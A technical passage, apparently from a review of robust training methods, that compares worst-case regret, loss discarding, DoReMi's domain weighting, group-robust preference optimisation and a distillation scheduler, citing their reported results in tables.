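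They also give an example that favours worst-case loss, which I'll write with a small gap of 0.01:

| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| $f_2$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects $f_2$, although $f_3$ would reduce the loss on distribution 2 by 0.50 while increasing it on distribution 1 by 0.01. This happens because $f_1$ has zero loss on distribution 1, which makes the benchmark there much lower than the loss of either other model. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could cause this in practice.

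Regret can be estimated more accurately than loss, because two models' losses on the same example share much of the noise, and subtracting one from the other removes it. For squared loss and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the sampling error in the worst-case regret can shrink like $1/n$ in the number of examples if a single model has almost no regret on every distribution. The error in the worst-case loss can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, these rates give errors of 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

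In practice, nobody knows $F_i^*$. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first trains the best model for every distribution, then repeatedly trains a shared model on a weighted blend and raises the weights of the distributions with the most regret. It needs one extra model per distribution, which means five for five hospitals but a million for a million phones. Most phones also hold too little data to estimate $F_i^*$. For example, a writer with 179 images of 62 kinds of character has about three of each. A network trained on those images alone would probably fit them perfectly, giving an estimate of zero and making regret equal to loss. On fresh images, the same network would probably do worse than the shared model, so the writer's estimated regret would be negative.

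*FOCUS* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines fairness between clients in terms of regret. Its example is hospitals with noisy labels, which shouldn't make the model worse for the others. It measures unfairness as the largest difference in regret between any two clients. By this measure, a model with regrets of 0.30 and 0.30 is perfectly fair and one with regrets of 0 and 0.05 isn't, even though the second is better for both clients. Minimising the largest regret is safer.

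### Discarding the highest losses

A simpler response to bad data is to ignore the very worst losses and train on the next worst. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) does this for individual examples, without knowing which group each belongs to. With a batch of 1,000 examples, a discard fraction of 1% and a tail threshold of 0.2, the algorithm drops the 10 highest losses and trains on the next 198.

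Zhai and colleagues were motivated by an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Training on the worst losses gave lower and more erratic accuracy than training on the average loss. They then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. This made training on the worst losses stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, it became unstable again, while training on the average loss barely changed.

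The label flips show convincingly that wrong labels disproportionately harm worst-case training. The removals are harder to interpret because models for this task are right only about 69% of the time, so many of the 1,000 "outliers" may have been people who were recorded correctly but did the less likely thing.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. Worst-case training here guards against every distribution within a fixed $\chi^2$ distance of the training data. The last two columns show results with the discarding step added.

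| Dataset | Average training: average | Average training: worst group | Worst-case: average | Worst-case: worst group | With discarding: average | With discarding: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.0 | 53.9 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 | 68.3 |
| Toxic comments | 92.0 | 64.6 | 90.1 | 65.6 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

On CelebA, protecting the worst group lowered average accuracy by about 12 points. Most of that group's gain came from worst-case training, and discarding added only half a point, well within the uncertainty. Discarding helped more with the superquantile, raising worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on toxic comments. All the test groups also appeared in training.

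Discarding the examples with the highest losses may remove a real minority. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, point out that DORO assumes outliers have higher losses than minority examples, and that this can easily be false. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data, so discarding 1% could in principle remove the whole group. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the worst group was highest when they discarded 0.5% of the data and fell when they discarded more. They chose these settings using validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose a model without those labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) observes that DORO also has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

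Zeng and colleagues use the direction in which each example would push the model's parameters, instead of the size of its loss. Members of a neglected group should push in similar directions, and unrelated errors in scattered ones. On the Waterbirds pictures, grouping examples by these directions matched the true groups with a score of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.39 for grouping by image features. This protects minorities large enough to form a cluster, but a single phone owner with unique habits would still look like an error.

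### Text domains and excess loss

Developers of language models face the same choice when they decide how much of each kind of text to train on. Computer code is more predictable than conversation, so the domain with the highest loss needn't be the one that most needs more data. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, therefore use excess loss, which is the loss above that of a reference model. Their method has three steps:

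1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model to minimise the largest excess loss over the domains, and record the average weight that each domain receives.
3. Discard both small models and train a large one in the ordinary way, drawing text from each domain in proportion to its recorded weight.

Excess loss resembles regret but takes much less compute, since it uses one reference model instead of a separate benchmark for each domain. But it's less accurate. If the default mixture contains too little of some domain, the reference model will do badly on it too, and the excess loss will understate how poorly the model serves that domain.

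Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a collection of 22 text domains. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific preprints fell from 11% to 0.4%. The table gives log-perplexities on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Model | Worst domain | Average over domains |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, default weights | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 8 billion parameters, DoReMi weights | 1.46 | 1.40 |
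| 1 billion parameters, default weights | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| 1 billion parameters, trained directly on worst-case excess loss | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| 1 billion parameters, DoReMi weights | 1.92 | 1.83 |

The large model improved on all 22 domains, including those whose share of the training data had shrunk, so protecting the worst domain did not hurt the others. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that what a model learns from the other domains carries over to them. It probably also helps that the domains seldom conflict. A model can tell a court ruling from a chat log and treat them differently, but it can't do that for two reviewers who use the same words to mean different ratings.

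When Xie and colleagues used the raw loss without subtracting the reference loss, the final model's accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks didn't improve as much. The 1-billion-parameter model trained directly for the worst case did worse than the default model on every domain. DoReMi's success therefore supports using worst-case training to choose a data mixture, but not to train the final model. The tests covered standard tasks and new text from known domains, but no data from identifiable users, seen or unseen.

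### Annotators from five countries

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and people disagree. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest loss over groups of annotators. Let $h$ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. In their experiment on real opinions, the objective was

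$$\min_w\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_g\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $g$ is the group and $\beta$ sets the target for $h$. As before, a bound on the largest group loss also covers every mixture of the groups.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in the country, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Compared with training on the average loss, training on the worst-case loss lowered the highest loss in any country, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. They warn that the worst-case objective can lower average performance, and propose a parameter to balance average against worst-case performance. They also say the objective offers no significant advantage when the groups are of similar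 size and difficulty.

The model receives the group as part of the prompt, so it can give different answers for Nigeria and Japan. This removes the conflict between groups that would otherwise limit a shared model, but it also narrows the guarantee. A sixth country's label would never have appeared in training, so its data wouldn't be a mixture of the other five countries' data, even if its people's opinions were. The experiment also provides little evidence about individuals. If 40% of Egyptians choose one answer and 30% another, training treats the 40% answer as Egypt's preference and doesn't reward the model for giving the other. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test unseen countries or individual annotators. They also used the raw loss, so a country whose opinions are hard to predict gains weight whether or not the model could do better for it.

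### Protecting skills that get worse

In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues encountered all these problems at once. They trained one small language model to imitate three specialist models, for mathematics, code and following instructions. The small model writes a response, and the relevant specialist scores each word by how far its predictions differ from the small model's. A scheduler sets the weight of each domain.

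Standard group DRO worked poorly as the scheduler. The domain with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, and more than half the time its lead was smaller than the noise. One temporary jump in the code loss raised that domain's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed. When the scheduler used the raw loss, code eventually received the entire budget because its losses were naturally larger. Instruction following received almost nothing, even though it was getting worse.

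Chen and colleagues limit the effect of noise and sudden jumps, and compare each domain's loss with its own lowest so far. Suppose code has a loss of 0.040, its lowest yet, and instruction following has risen from a low of 0.010 to 0.015. Weighting by raw loss would favour code. Their rule instead gives code no extra weight and multiplies the share of instruction following by 1.5, then rescales the shares to add up to one. This comparison requires no extra model, but a domain the model has never learned well gets no extra weight, because it has no earlier, lower loss to compare with.

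The table gives the mean score on two benchmarks per domain, in per cent, calculated from their results. The last row comes from one run and the others from three.

| Scheduler | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| Standard group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 | 31.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' full method | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 | 32.9 |
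| Full method without worst-case weighting | 26.0 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 32.9 |

The full method beat both alternatives in every domain, so here too the weakest domain improved without making the others worse. But removing the worst-case weighting left the mean unchanged and lowered the code score by only about 0.1 points. Removing the protection against noise lowered the mean by 0.6 points, so most of the improvement over group DRO seems to come from steadier measurement. All the tests were benchmarks, with no data from individual users. The benchmark closest to an unseen source used instructions with kinds of constraint absent from training, and it was the only one of the six on which the full method didn't score highest.
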